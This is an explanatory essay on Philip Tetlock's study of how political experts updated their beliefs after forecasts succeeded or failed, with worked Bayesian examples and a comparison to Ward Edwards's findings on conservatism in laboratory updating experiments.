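# Why Experts Changed Their Minds Too Little in Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment

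## How did Tetlock test whether experts change their minds enough, and what did he find?

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, then at the University of California, Berkeley, is known mainly for its harsh verdict on the accuracy of political experts' forecasts. Its fourth chapter examines how much the experts changed their beliefs after learning whether a forecast was right. Before the outcome, Tetlock asked them for the numbers he needed to calculate how much it should raise or lower their confidence in their view of the world. Afterwards, he compared the calculated change with the actual one. On average, the experts changed their minds too little. After a failed forecast, those most devoted to a single big theory moved only about a fifth as far as they should have.

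Tetlock's interest in this question went back to the last years of the Cold War. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), a public talk, he recalled watching conservative and liberal political advisers explain away their failed forecasts after Gorbachev rose and the Soviet Union collapsed. The conservatives had been sure that the USSR was permanent, and the liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot. Tetlock thought this fitted an older phrase, "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", which means a situation in which people learn nothing no matter what happens.

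### The experts, the questions and the scale

The study ran for almost twenty years, from the 1980s into the early 2000s. The participants were 284 people whose work included commenting on politics and economics or advising others about them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert answered questions both inside and outside that field.

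A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Collins gives the examples of whether a government will lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and whether GDP growth will be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent.

Tschoegl and Armstrong put the total number of forecasts at 82,361 by 2003, but *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), an article by Tetlock and colleagues, gives about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts every probability separately, while the smaller one counts questions. If each question had three probabilities, 82,361 probabilities would cover roughly 27,500 questions, which is close to 29,000 but doesn't match it.

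Tetlock also asked the experts how they think, and used their answers to place them on a scale from hedgehog to fox. The labels come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog explains events through one big theory and extends it confidently to new cases, while a fox draws on many partial explanations and doubts grand theories. The labels describe which way an expert leans, and many experts fall in the middle.

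The scale came from a questionnaire. Some of its items were taken from an existing measure of the "need for closure", meaning how much a person dislikes leaving a question open. Tetlock ran a factor analysis on the answers, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together and how strongly. The blog Overcoming Bias later used the questions, with rescaled weights, in a test for its readers, *Quiz: Fox or Hedgehog?*. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Expert Political Judgment* (2006) praises the research but complains that the book doesn't describe the scale quite well enough for readers to work out their own position on it.

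The scale predicted accuracy, while most other factors did not. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, and Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that style of thinking correlated more strongly with accuracy than education, experience, access to classified information or ideology did.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How accurately experts forecast doesn't determine how well they learn from the results. To judge their learning, Tetlock measured how much they changed their minds against the standard of Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that specifies how evidence should change confidence in a hypothesis.

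The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Someone who gives a view a probability of 0.80, and its rival the remaining 0.20, holds odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Before the evidence arrives, that 0.80 is the person's *prior*; the probability the person gives the view afterwards is the *posterior*. The rule connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one view is right, divided by its probability if the rival view is right. If the evidence is equally likely under both views, the ratio is 1 and the odds on the first view should stay the same. If the evidence is three times as likely under the rival view, the ratio is one third, and the odds on the first view should fall to a third of what they were.

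Bayes' rule computes a posterior from a prior and a likelihood ratio, wherever those numbers come from. Tetlock could therefore test experts using only inputs they supplied themselves.

### The reputational bet, step by step

With an election due, a hypothetical expert thinks the governing party is decaying internally and will lose power. The leading rival school thinks the party is secure as long as the economy holds up.

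Tetlock's procedure begins with the expert's confidence in their own view of the forces at work. Say it is 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for the rival view. Next come the conditional forecasts. How likely is each of the three outcomes if the expert's own view is right? And how likely is each if the rival view is right? Tetlock called these paired probabilities a *reputational bet*, because in stating them the expert puts the standing of a whole outlook at risk on the result. Here is one such bet, with the consequences that Bayes' rule draws from it:

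| Election result | Probability if own view is right | Probability if rival view is right | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in own view should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party loses ground | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| Party keeps its position | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.57 |
| Party gains ground | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

Everything in the last column follows from numbers the expert gave before anyone voted.

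Suppose the party keeps its position after the election. That outcome had a probability of 0.20 under the expert's view and 0.60 under the rival view. The odds that the expert's view is right therefore fall from 4 to 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, which is a probability of 0.57. Counting cases gives the same result. In a hundred situations like this one, the expert's view is right in 80, and the party keeps its position in a fifth of those, which makes 16. The rival view is right in the other 20, and the party keeps its position in 12 of those. So the party keeps its position in 28 of the hundred situations, and the expert's view is right in 16 of those 28, or 0.57.

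The drop from 0.80 to 0.57, about 23 percentage points, is the *prescribed shift*. Finally, Tetlock interviewed the expert again and asked how confident they still were in their original view. The *share of the prescribed shift* is the actual change in confidence divided by the prescribed shift. A share of 100% is full Bayesian updating, a share between zero and 100% is underupdating, and a negative share means that the expert moved the wrong way.

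Having the experts' first answers on record was important because, as Collins notes, many later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. An expert who actually said 0.20 but remembers saying 0.45 won't feel much need to reconsider.

The test measures whether experts update consistently with their own earlier estimates, not whether their theories were any good or whether 0.80 was a sensible level of confidence. An expert with an absurd theory could score 100% by giving honest estimates beforehand and then updating as those estimates required. The experts had also decided for themselves how much the election should matter, so it would be hard for them to complain that an outsider had decided it. The arithmetic assumes that the expert's view and the rival view are the only two possibilities. If a third view deserves some of the probability, the odds between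 the first two still change as the rule says, but 0.57 is no longer the right figure for the expert's overall confidence.

### How far the experts moved

The commonly cited figures come from reviews of the book. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, gives all four. The table adds what each share would mean for the invented expert, who starts at 0.80 and sees the party either keep its position, which makes the forecast wrong, or lose ground, which makes it right.

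| | Share of prescribed shift after a wrong forecast | Confidence falls from 0.80 to | Share after a right forecast | Confidence rises from 0.80 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 100% | 0.57 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Foxes | 59% | 0.67 | 60% | 0.88 |
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 0.76 | 80% | 0.91 |

Collins reports the same 59% and 19% for wrong forecasts. Only LeCompte reports the 60% and 80% for right ones, so those two figures are somewhat less certain until someone checks them against the book.

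We can also read the hedgehogs' 19% as showing how little weight they gave the election result. By the expert's own bet, the result favoured the rival view by 3 to 1. An expert who ends at 0.76 has treated it as favouring that view by only about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. The fox who ends at 0.67 has treated it as favouring that view by about 2 to 1.

Both foxes and hedgehogs changed their minds less than they should have, whether their forecasts proved right or wrong. The foxes fell short by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The hedgehogs raised their confidence in their views by most of the amount they should have when they were right, but lowered it by only a little of that amount when they were wrong.

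Over a run of forecasts, this lopsidedness does more harm than the shortfall itself. If 0.80 is the right level of confidence for the expert before the election, the chance that the party loses ground is 0.60, and the chance of one of the other two results is 0.40. An expert who updates fully can expect no change on average, because the likely small rise in confidence and the less likely larger falls each come to 8 points when weighted by their chances. (If they didn't cancel, the expert would know in advance which way to move and should have moved already.) With the foxes' shares, the expected rise and fall are both a little under 5 points, so they still nearly cancel, and foxes who update this way learn slowly. With the hedgehogs' shares, the expected rise is 6.4 points and the expected fall 1.5. Hedgehogs who updated like this would drift towards certainty, gaining about 5 points of confidence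 from an average question without having learned anything to justify it.

According to both reviews, hedgehogs sometimes moved in the wrong direction, and LeCompte describes them as more confident in their original position after the failure than before it. An expert who went from 0.80 to 0.85 after the party kept its position would have made about minus 22% of the prescribed shift. Cases like this make the 19% average harder to interpret. Three hedgehogs who each made 40% of the prescribed shift and one who moved 44% of the prescribed distance in the wrong direction would also average 19%, but that would be a rather different finding from four hedgehogs who all moved only slightly.

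The method of averaging also matters. When a bet hardly separates the two views, the prescribed shift is tiny, and dividing by it can give a huge positive or negative share. An expert who should have dropped by one point and instead rose by five has a share of minus 500%. A few such experts would distort an average of individual shares, but they would barely affect the total actual shift divided by the total prescribed shift. Neither review reports which method Tetlock used or how many experts each figure covers. The gap between 19% and 59% is wide enough that the order of the two groups is probably right, but the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

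Experts who make only a small share of the prescribed shift can still move a lot. Hedgehogs typically made bolder predictions than foxes, LeCompte reports, and a bolder bet brings a larger prescribed shift when it fails. Suppose the expert had given the party only a 0.05 chance of keeping its position, while the rival view gave it 0.60. Confidence should then drop from 0.80 to 0.25. Making 19% of that shift means a fall of about 10 points, to 0.70, which is more than twice the 4-point fall in the milder example. So a hedgehog can reasonably feel that a failure has lowered their confidence noticeably, even though the bet called for a fall of 55 points.

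Tetlock had described the general pattern before the book came out. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) followed experts as events confirmed or contradicted their conditional forecasts. Many were overconfident and clung to their beliefs, especially those who strongly preferred simple explanations and closure. Experts who didn't change their minds often argued that their forecasts had not really failed.

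### Forecasting as if the rival view did not exist

A second finding concerns the forecasts themselves, before any outcome was known. Someone who is 80% sure of a theory should let the other 20% into the forecast. The probability of an outcome is then a weighted average of what the two views imply. For the party keeping its position, that is

0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.28

Few experts did anything like this unprompted. Collins reports that when Tetlock broke their predictions down into these components, the experts had almost always worked out the odds by assuming their own interpretation was correct. LeCompte likewise says they assigned probabilities as though they were 100% right and people who disagreed were wrong. The invented expert would therefore give the party a 0.20 chance of keeping its position, although the expert's own beliefs imply 0.28, and a 0.70 chance of losing ground,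 although they imply 0.60.

If the expert's 0.80 is itself well judged, then over many such forecasts the events this expert calls 70% likely will happen only 60% of the time, which makes the expert overconfident by ten points. The error grows as the expert's confidence in the theory falls. An expert who is 60% confident in the theory should put the party's chance of losing ground at 0.50, but one who ignores the rival view will still say 0.70. Experts can therefore admit considerable doubt about their theory when asked about it directly and still make forecasts that ignore that doubt.

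The habit of leaving the rival view out of a forecast also affects updating. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior multiplied by the probability of the outcome on one's own view, divided by the overall probability of the outcome. With the correct overall probability of 0.28, the posterior is 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.28 = 0.57, as before. With the 0.20 that the expert announced, it is 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.20 = 0.80, the same as the prior. An expert who ignores the rival view both when forecasting and when the result comes in will therefore mistake evidence for bad luck and see no reason to update.

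That can't fully explain the results. Collins says that both foxes and hedgehogs neglected rival views when they set their probabilities, yet after a wrong forecast the foxes made about three times as much of the prescribed shift as the hedgehogs did. The cancelling also works the same way after right and wrong forecasts, so by itself it would have kept the hedgehogs from shifting in either case. But they made 80% of the prescribed shift after a right forecast.

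## Were the experts wrong to move so little?

A failed forecast is sometimes only weak evidence against the theory behind it, and many of the experts argued that this was true of their own failed forecasts. Tetlock, who had collected such arguments for years before the book appeared, called them *belief-system defences* and accepted that any of them could be right in a particular case. The harder question is whether they were right often enough to excuse the experts as a group, and the hedgehogs in particular.

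### Confidence after a failed forecast

Tetlock reported an early version of the research in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. He asked specialists on countries such as the Soviet Union and South Africa to forecast political developments, and surveyed them again once the outcomes were known. Most of those who had been wrong had not seriously changed their beliefs.

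Some of those who failed had expected in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian. They tended to argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded and would have proved them right if it had. South Africa specialists who had expected white minority rule to last tended to believe that it could easily have lasted if not for F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Both arguments are *close-call counterfactuals*, claims that history nearly took another course.

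Among the experts who had been wrong, those with a high need for closure relied on such defences the most. This would fit the idea that people who dislike open questions use close-call claims to stay confident. But Tetlock recorded both the claims and the experts' confidence after the outcome, so confidence could also have led to the claims. An expert who was still confident for some other reason might conclude that the forecast had only just failed.

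Experts were less willing to accept close calls that threatened their theories. Tetlock asked specialists, for example, whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airbases and radar stations. A German victory would conflict with the theory that states always combine to stop a power that threatens to dominate them, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. Believers in the theory were sceptical of such claims, and most often replied that the change would have made little difference in the end. Here too, experts with a high need for closure resisted the most.

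The 1998 paper had no Bayesian benchmark, as Tetlock acknowledged. Experts who stayed confident after a failed prediction were not necessarily making a mistake. If they had thought the outcome about equally likely under their own view and a rival one, it gave them no reason to lose confidence. The reputational bets in the book provide the benchmark the paper lacked.

Tetlock followed more forecasts in Studies 6 to 12 of a 1999 article, which he later condensed into the chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Experts who had been more confident used more defences when they turned out to be wrong. Those who relied heavily on defences hardly changed their confidence, while the rest lowered theirs. Most of the failure to update therefore came from people who had an argument for not updating, so whether they were wrong to move so little depends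 a good deal on how good those arguments were.

### The seven defences and the role of memory

The book lists seven defences, which LeCompte summarises. The examples below of outside shock and bad luck use the invented expert who expected the governing party to lose ground. The other examples are arguments that experts in the study made.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | The conditions attached to the forecast were never met. |
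| An outside shock intervened | A foreign crisis just before the vote rallied people round the government. |
| It was a close call | The 1991 coup in Moscow almost succeeded. |
| The timing was off | The trend is irreversible, and the forecast period was too short to show it. |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast such things, so the failure means little. |
| It was the right mistake | It is better to be safe than sorry. |
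| It was bad luck | A one-in-five chance came up, as such chances sometimes do. |

Some of these defences fit badly with the confidence the experts showed at the start. Collins notes that forecasters who had thought they were good at forecasting ended up sounding like radical sceptics about its value. If politics is too unpredictable for failed forecasts to count against experts, successful ones shouldn't count in their favour either, and experts should say so before the result. Experts can also blame bad luck, since an event with a one-in-five chance does happen one time in five. But the event is still evidence against their view if it had a three-in-five chance under the rival view.

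Hindsight bias made all of this easier. The experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and, according to LeCompte, other people's as less accurate. The bias was stronger in hedgehogs, one of whom suggested that it might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

Even a moderate memory error can make an expert update far too little. Suppose the invented expert remembers giving the party a 0.45 chance of keeping its position, when the real figure was 0.20. Correct updating on the misremembered number lowers the expert's confidence from 0.80 to 0.75, a fall of 5 points instead of the 23 that the real figure required. That is 22% of the prescribed shift, close to the hedgehogs' average of 19%. After a success, the same bias makes experts update more, because they remember having been surer of what happened and so think their view deserves more credit. Hindsight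 could therefore account for some of the hedgehogs' lopsided record without any deliberate excuse-making, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

### When is a defence justified?

The best argument for the experts is an old one in the philosophy of science, associated with the physicist Pierre Duhem. Deriving a prediction from a theory also requires background assumptions, and when the prediction fails, one of those may be wrong instead of the theory. An expert who says "my account of the party was right, but I hadn't reckoned on a war" may be correct.

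The reputational bet already allows for this, though. Suppose the expert sees a one-in-five chance of a foreign crisis that would rally voters round the government. On the expert's own view, the party has a 0.60 chance of keeping its position if the crisis comes and a 0.10 chance if it doesn't. Together these give the 0.20 in the original bet:

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20

Suppose that under the rival view the party has a 0.60 chance of keeping its position whether or not there is a crisis, and that the crisis is equally likely under both views. If the crisis comes and the party keeps its position, that result was equally likely under both views, so the excuse is completely sound and the expert should stay at 0.80. If there is no crisis and the party still keeps its position, the result was six times as likely under the rival view. Confidence should then fall to 0.40, a drop of 40 points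 rather than the 23 in the original calculation.

By the expert's own numbers, the party will keep its position in 28 of every hundred such elections, 12 with a crisis and 16 without. The right average fall is zero in the 12 and 40 points in the 16, or 23 points overall, as before. So good excuses reduce the shift that some experts should make but increase it for experts who don't have one, and the average doesn't change. If experts in general moved too little, either too many of them claimed the excuse or their original bets left out the risk of a crisis. Leaving it out would make the bets overconfident, which is a different kind of mistake.

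Near misses work the same way. Keeping power by two hundred votes is weaker evidence against the expert than a comfortable win, so a comfortable win must be stronger evidence than the expert allowed for in the bet. News that arrives between the interviews can also raise or lower confidence. An expert who expects that news to be favourable on balance should have been more confident from the start.

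This averaging needs many separate outcomes, and the experts in the 1998 study had forecast only a few. If the Moscow coup came close to succeeding, a whole group of Soviet specialists had the same good excuse. Such shared luck could explain part of the general shortfall. It could explain the gap between hedgehogs and foxes only if the hedgehogs' failures were more excusable, or if the later news happened to favour them. The second possibility is hard to believe, because the hedgehogs held very different ideologies and the same news could hardly have supported them all.

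The test's assumption that there are only two views is more of a problem. Suppose the expert gives the rival view only 0.10 and a third view the other 0.10, and the third view made the party's survival very unlikely, at 0.05. The failed forecast then counts against the third view as well, and the expert's confidence should fall by only 9 points, to 0.71. A hedgehog who moved 4 points, or 19% of the original 23, would have made about half the correct shift. (A third view that strongly predicted the party's survival would make the correct shift larger than 23 points.) So the general shortfall may be somewhat smaller than the published percentages suggest. But foxes entertain many partial explanations, so they should have had more unlisted alternatives in mind than hedgehogs did. If anything, that would make foxes appear to move less than hedgehogs.

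The hedgehogs' record after successes is hard to reconcile with any of these defences. An expert who decides that single elections are noisy, or that the bet exaggerated how much depended on one, should discount successes as well as failures. The foxes' shares, about 60% after both, are consistent with this. The hedgehogs discounted their failures far more heavily than their successes, so they can't have been applying the same discount to both.

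### The allowances Tetlock made

In Chapter 6 of the book, Tetlock took up the hedgehogs' objections and rescored the forecasts to see whether the ranking would change. Most of these adjustments concern accuracy, but they also bear on belief change, because experts whose forecasts were nearly right have less reason to revise their beliefs.

LeCompte reports that adjusting for question difficulty helped both groups, so the hedgehogs didn't catch up. Extra credit for bold predictions that came true didn't make up for the bold ones that failed. Allowing for disputes over what had happened didn't help either, because hedgehogs and foxes raised them about equally often. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, since hedgehogs had more misses to be credited for, but closed it only when the credit was implausibly generous.

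According to Collins, Tetlock's experts commonly called their own failures near misses, but almost none said that a rival's failed prediction should be excused as one. This is probably the strongest evidence against the close-call defence, because a person who honestly thinks that small accidents often change the course of history should think so about other people's forecasts too. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as determined and the recent past, in which their own forecasts had been tested, as full of accidents.

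Hedgehogs had a better argument about new information in general, which was that evidence against well-established knowledge deserves extra scrutiny. Bayes' rule supports this up to a point, because when a source that is sometimes wrong reports something surprising, the most likely explanation may be an error. But someone who reasons this way should be swayed more by good evidence than by bad, and LeCompte says hedgehogs were less responsive than foxes to the quality of the data that challenged them. The argument also barely applies to the reputational bets, where there was usually no serious doubt about who had won the election.

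Resistance to changing one's mind did help in another of Tetlock's exercises. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, and had them divide the question into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have summed to 1, but Collins reports that they summed to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. When the experts had to bring the total back to 1, foxes did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Foxes were too easily moved by possibilities they had only imagined. Ignoring an imagined scenario is quite different from ignoring an election result, though, because only the election result is evidence.

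Collins thinks a better defence is that public forecasters are really after influence or reputation, which confidence helps them gain. That may well explain why hedgehogs do well in the media. It explains less about the study, because the experts in it were anonymous. According to LeCompte, Tetlock also found that wanting to influence events was unrelated both to being a hedgehog and to accuracy.

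### Objections from other scholars

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but argued on Econlib (2005) that its questions were unrepresentative. Tetlock had avoided questions that experts would find dumb, which left out matters they agree on and are probably right about. Caplan later wrote on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", where "chimps" is Tetlock's name for random guessing. Collins accepts part of this criticism but replies that simple rules, such as predicting more of the same, did better than the experts on the same questions.

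The objection has less force for belief change. An expert who finds a question hard can give similar probabilities under both views, so the prescribed shift will be small. Caplan's point does limit how far the result extends. Tetlock showed that experts cling to contested theories, but it doesn't follow that economists should be quicker to give up their settled findings.

Tetlock and colleagues later returned to some questions that they said gave the experts a "sporting chance". *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving matters, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. These forecasts could not be fully scored until 2022. The paper also argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts in the original study had done. But this work tests accuracy, and provides little evidence about whether anyone updated properly.

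The finance professor John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in a debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). He argued that economists mostly forecast what will happen if a government adopts some policy, and that a few firm principles work better for these conditional forecasts than a mixture of approaches. His example was Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Friedman was right, but one successful hedgehog doesn't show how well hedgehogs do on average.

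Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the idea deserved a test but that testing it would be very hard, because forecasters can always say that the policy was not carried out as they meant. They doubted the idea partly because people are bad at judging complicated combinations of events. That reply seems to miss Cochrane's point a little. An expert could be bad at estimating the chance that a tax rise happens *and* reduces work, but good at estimating the chance that it reduces work *if* it happens. In the same debate, the economist Robin Hanson made the more practical suggestion of collecting many conditional forecasts and scoring only those whose conditions came true.

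Even if Cochrane is right, the hedgehogs still failed to update. If a theory is good for judging policies but nearly useless for predicting elections, its supporters should expect to learn little about it from elections, and their bets should reflect that. The hedgehogs stated bets that gave the results real weight, but then mostly discounted results that went against them.

In a symposium on the book in the journal *Critical Review*, to which Tetlock wrote a reply, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued in *Judging Judgment* that Tetlock had recruited experts for their knowledge of facts rather than of theory and method. Researchers who apply general laws through explicit models were rare in the field, so that kind of hedgehog had barely been tested. Tetlock's defence in the book, that the hedgehogs were ideologically diverse, doesn't really answer this objection,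 because people of many ideologies can all rely on unaided judgment. In the Cato debate, Tetlock and Gardner called for open competitions between such models and the best alternatives. One alternative would be a simple average of experts' forecasts. Collins reports that the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average fox forecast, which means that much of the error in hedgehogs' forecasts cancels out when they are averaged.

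Bueno de Mesquita's objection therefore restricts the finding to experts who rely on their own judgment, as most political commentators do. There seems to be no published repeat of the reputational-bet test with other experts and questions, which makes it harder to say how widely the finding holds.

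## Is this the conservatism that Ward Edwards found?

Since the 1960s, psychologists had been using experiments with bags of poker chips to compare people's changes of mind with Bayes' rule. They usually found that people moved in the right direction but not far enough. Ward Edwards called this *conservatism*, in a sense unrelated to politics. The foxes' results look much like this, but the hedgehogs' do not, because hedgehogs fell short of the Bayesian change by far more after failures than after successes.

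### The bookbag experiment

In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards described experiments like this one. One bookbag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

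A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. Each blue chip therefore cancels a red one, which leaves four red chips:

(7/3)^8 × (3/7)^4 = (7/3)^4 ≈ 30

The bags were equally likely at the start, so the odds are now about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Typical answers were only 0.7 to 0.8. An answer of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify. People who gave that answer in effect ignored three quarters of the evidence.

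As a rough summary of many such experiments, Edwards wrote that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should. The shortfall varied with the task. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), Phillips and Edwards found that it shrank when each item of evidence was weaker. They described it with a single exponent, *c*:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

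An exponent of 1 means full Bayesian updating, and an exponent of 0 means ignoring the evidence. The answers of 0.70 and 0.80 in the bookbag problem correspond to exponents of 0.25 and 0.41.

### Why people fall short

*A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) compared the three main explanations for conservatism that psychologists had at the time. The first was that people misjudge the strength of each piece of evidence. When experimenters asked people what samples to expect from each bag, they spread their answers too evenly, as if surprising samples were more common than they are. Edwards objected that these people were judging whole samples, so they might have understood single chips well and gone wrong in combining them.

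The second explanation was that people combine evidence badly, and Edwards thought it was probably the major one. In several experiments, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to simulated military intelligence, people estimated the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence separately, and these estimates were then combined using Bayes' rule. The results were closer to optimal than the same people's overall judgments.

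Du Charme preferred a third explanation, that people dislike stating extreme numbers. His participants updated almost perfectly while the odds were moderate and updated too little only when the evidence called for more extreme odds. When he gave them different starting odds, the range in which they did well shifted to centre on the new starting point.

Misjudged evidence can't easily explain Tetlock's results, because the experts supplied both probabilities themselves. Bad combining is possible, since few people can multiply odds in their heads. But the experts had only one result to take in, and Du Charme notes that people handle the first item in a series almost optimally. (The starting odds in those experiments were even, which makes the multiplication trivial. An expert who starts at 0.80 has a harder sum to do.)

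A dislike of extreme numbers could keep experts from raising their confidence enough after a success, when it should go from 0.80 to 0.93. After a failure, the same dislike should make it easier for them to lower their confidence to 0.57, which is less extreme than 0.80. If people instead resist moving far from wherever they started, as Du Charme's second result suggests, they would change their confidence too little in both cases. Even then, a result that favours the rival view by only 3 to 1 is probably too weak to make them fall short by much.

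### Can random error look like conservatism?

Later researchers argued that people can look conservative without resisting evidence. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts showed that random errors in memory are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone judges a probability by recalling 100 past cases, and misremembers one in ten of them at random. If the event happened in 97 cases, the person will on average miss 9.7 of those and wrongly add 0.3 from the other three, so the average estimate is about 0.88. Random errors move estimates away from 0 and 1 because the more common outcome has more cases to misremember.

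Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, explained how random error can produce both of the patterns researchers had found, even in the same estimates. Judgments look underconfident when researchers average people's estimates for events with a given true probability. They can look overconfident when researchers instead take all the estimates of, say, 90% and count how often those events happen. Tetlock's finding that experts were overconfident forecasters is therefore consistent with his finding that they changed their minds too little.

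Error in the reputational bets would have a similar effect. An expert's settled opinion might be that the party has a 0.30 chance of keeping its position if the expert's own view is right and a 0.50 chance if the rival view is right. If the expert said 0.20 and 0.60 on the day of the interview, the prescribed shift would be 23 points when it should be 9, and an expert who moved those 9 points would seem to have made only 41% of the prescribed shift. Some errors would make bets too mild, but the bets that prescribe the largest shifts will tend to be the exaggerated ones. This could account for a good part of the foxes' shortfall.

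Random error doesn't explain the hedgehogs' pattern. Error in their first statement of confidence should even have worked against it. Experts who said 0.80 on an unusually confident day would tend to give a lower number next time whatever happened, which would make falls after failures look larger and rises after successes look smaller.

### The hedgehogs' drift

Tetlock's shares and Edwards's exponent measure the shortfall on different scales. The table converts between them for the invented expert, who starts at 0.80 and sees a result that favours the rival view by 3 to 1 or the expert's own view by 3.5 to 1. Tetlock did not publish the exponents, which are calculated from the reported averages.

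| | Share of prescribed shift | Exponent *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Bookbag answers of 0.70 to 0.80 | 43% to 64% | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Foxes after a wrong forecast | 59% | 0.64 |
| Foxes after a right forecast | 60% | 0.48 |
| Hedgehogs after a wrong forecast | 19% | 0.23 |
| Hedgehogs after a right forecast | 80% | 0.71 |

The foxes look like ordinary conservative updaters. Their exponents are higher than those in the bookbag problem, but their evidence was also much weaker, and Phillips and Edwards would have expected people to be less conservative with weaker evidence. The hedgehogs gave a success about three times the weight they gave a failure, so no single exponent describes how they updated.

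The hedgehogs' drift towards certainty can be put in a formula. For a Bayesian, the expected rise and the expected fall are equal. Call each of them *M*. People who make a share *r* of the prescribed rises and a share *f* of the prescribed falls can expect to move by

(r − f) × M

There is no drift if the two shares are equal, however small they are. In the three-outcome election, *M* was 8 points and the hedgehogs' drift was about 5. In a simpler bet with two outcomes, where the outcome the expert favours has a probability of 0.80 on the expert's view and 0.40 on the rival view, *M* is 6.4 points. Foxes can expect to gain less than a tenth of a point from such a forecast, while hedgehogs can expect to gain 3.9 points, or about 0.04 on the probability scale.

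Someone who starts at 0.80 and uses the same conservative exponent throughout will make a slightly larger share of the rises than of the falls, because of the way odds translate into probabilities. But in the three-outcome election this produces a drift of at most about 1.3 points, whatever the exponent. Most of the hedgehogs' 5 points must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is a bias towards favourable evidence.

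Laboratory researchers knew of such a bias. Du Charme cites several experiments from the 1960s in which people revised their opinions more readily when a chip supported the bag they already favoured, which psychologists called the inertia effect, and one experiment that found the reverse. Of three later economics experiments that tested for the effect, one found it and two did not. But people have much more to argue about in an election than in the colour of a chip, so the bias could well be stronger among political experts.

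Pitz, Downing and Reinhold, who found the effect in 1967, suggested that people who are fairly sure their bag holds 80% red chips aren't surprised by one blue chip, so they don't lower their confidence. They forget to ask how much less surprising a blue chip would be if the bag were mostly blue. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake in their forecasts, but that mistake alone doesn't explain why hedgehogs treated failures and successes so differently. Belief-system defences could explain the difference, since experts have little reason to look for excuses after a success.

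### When do people overreact?

People sometimes move too far. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are green and the rest are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The chance that the cab was green is 41%, but the most common answer in one experiment was 80%, which ignores how rare green cabs are. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*. Experts with the same habit would give too little weight to their own prior of 0.80 and move too far after a failed forecast, whereas the hedgehogs moved too little.

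The strength of the evidence explains some of the difference between the two errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. People reacted too little to strong evidence, as in the older experiments, but too much to weak evidence, which the older experiments had hardly tested. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. Augenblick and his colleagues suggest that people usually know which way to change their estimate but not by how much, so they settle on a moderate change.

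The same pattern appeared in basketball fans' predictions of who would win a game and in the prices of sports bets and stock options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news meant little, and too little when the outcome was near.

In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people switch from overreacting to underreacting when a card favours one deck by about 1.8 to 1. The invented election results are stronger than that, so people should underreact to them, but only slightly. According to the curve fitted in that version, people would treat a 3 to 1 result as about 2.6 to 1. The invented expert would then make 84% of the prescribed shift after the failure and 89% after the success. Applying a result about cards to political experts is a big stretch, but it suggests that the hedgehogs' 80% after a success was nearly normal and their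 19% after a failure was far below normal.

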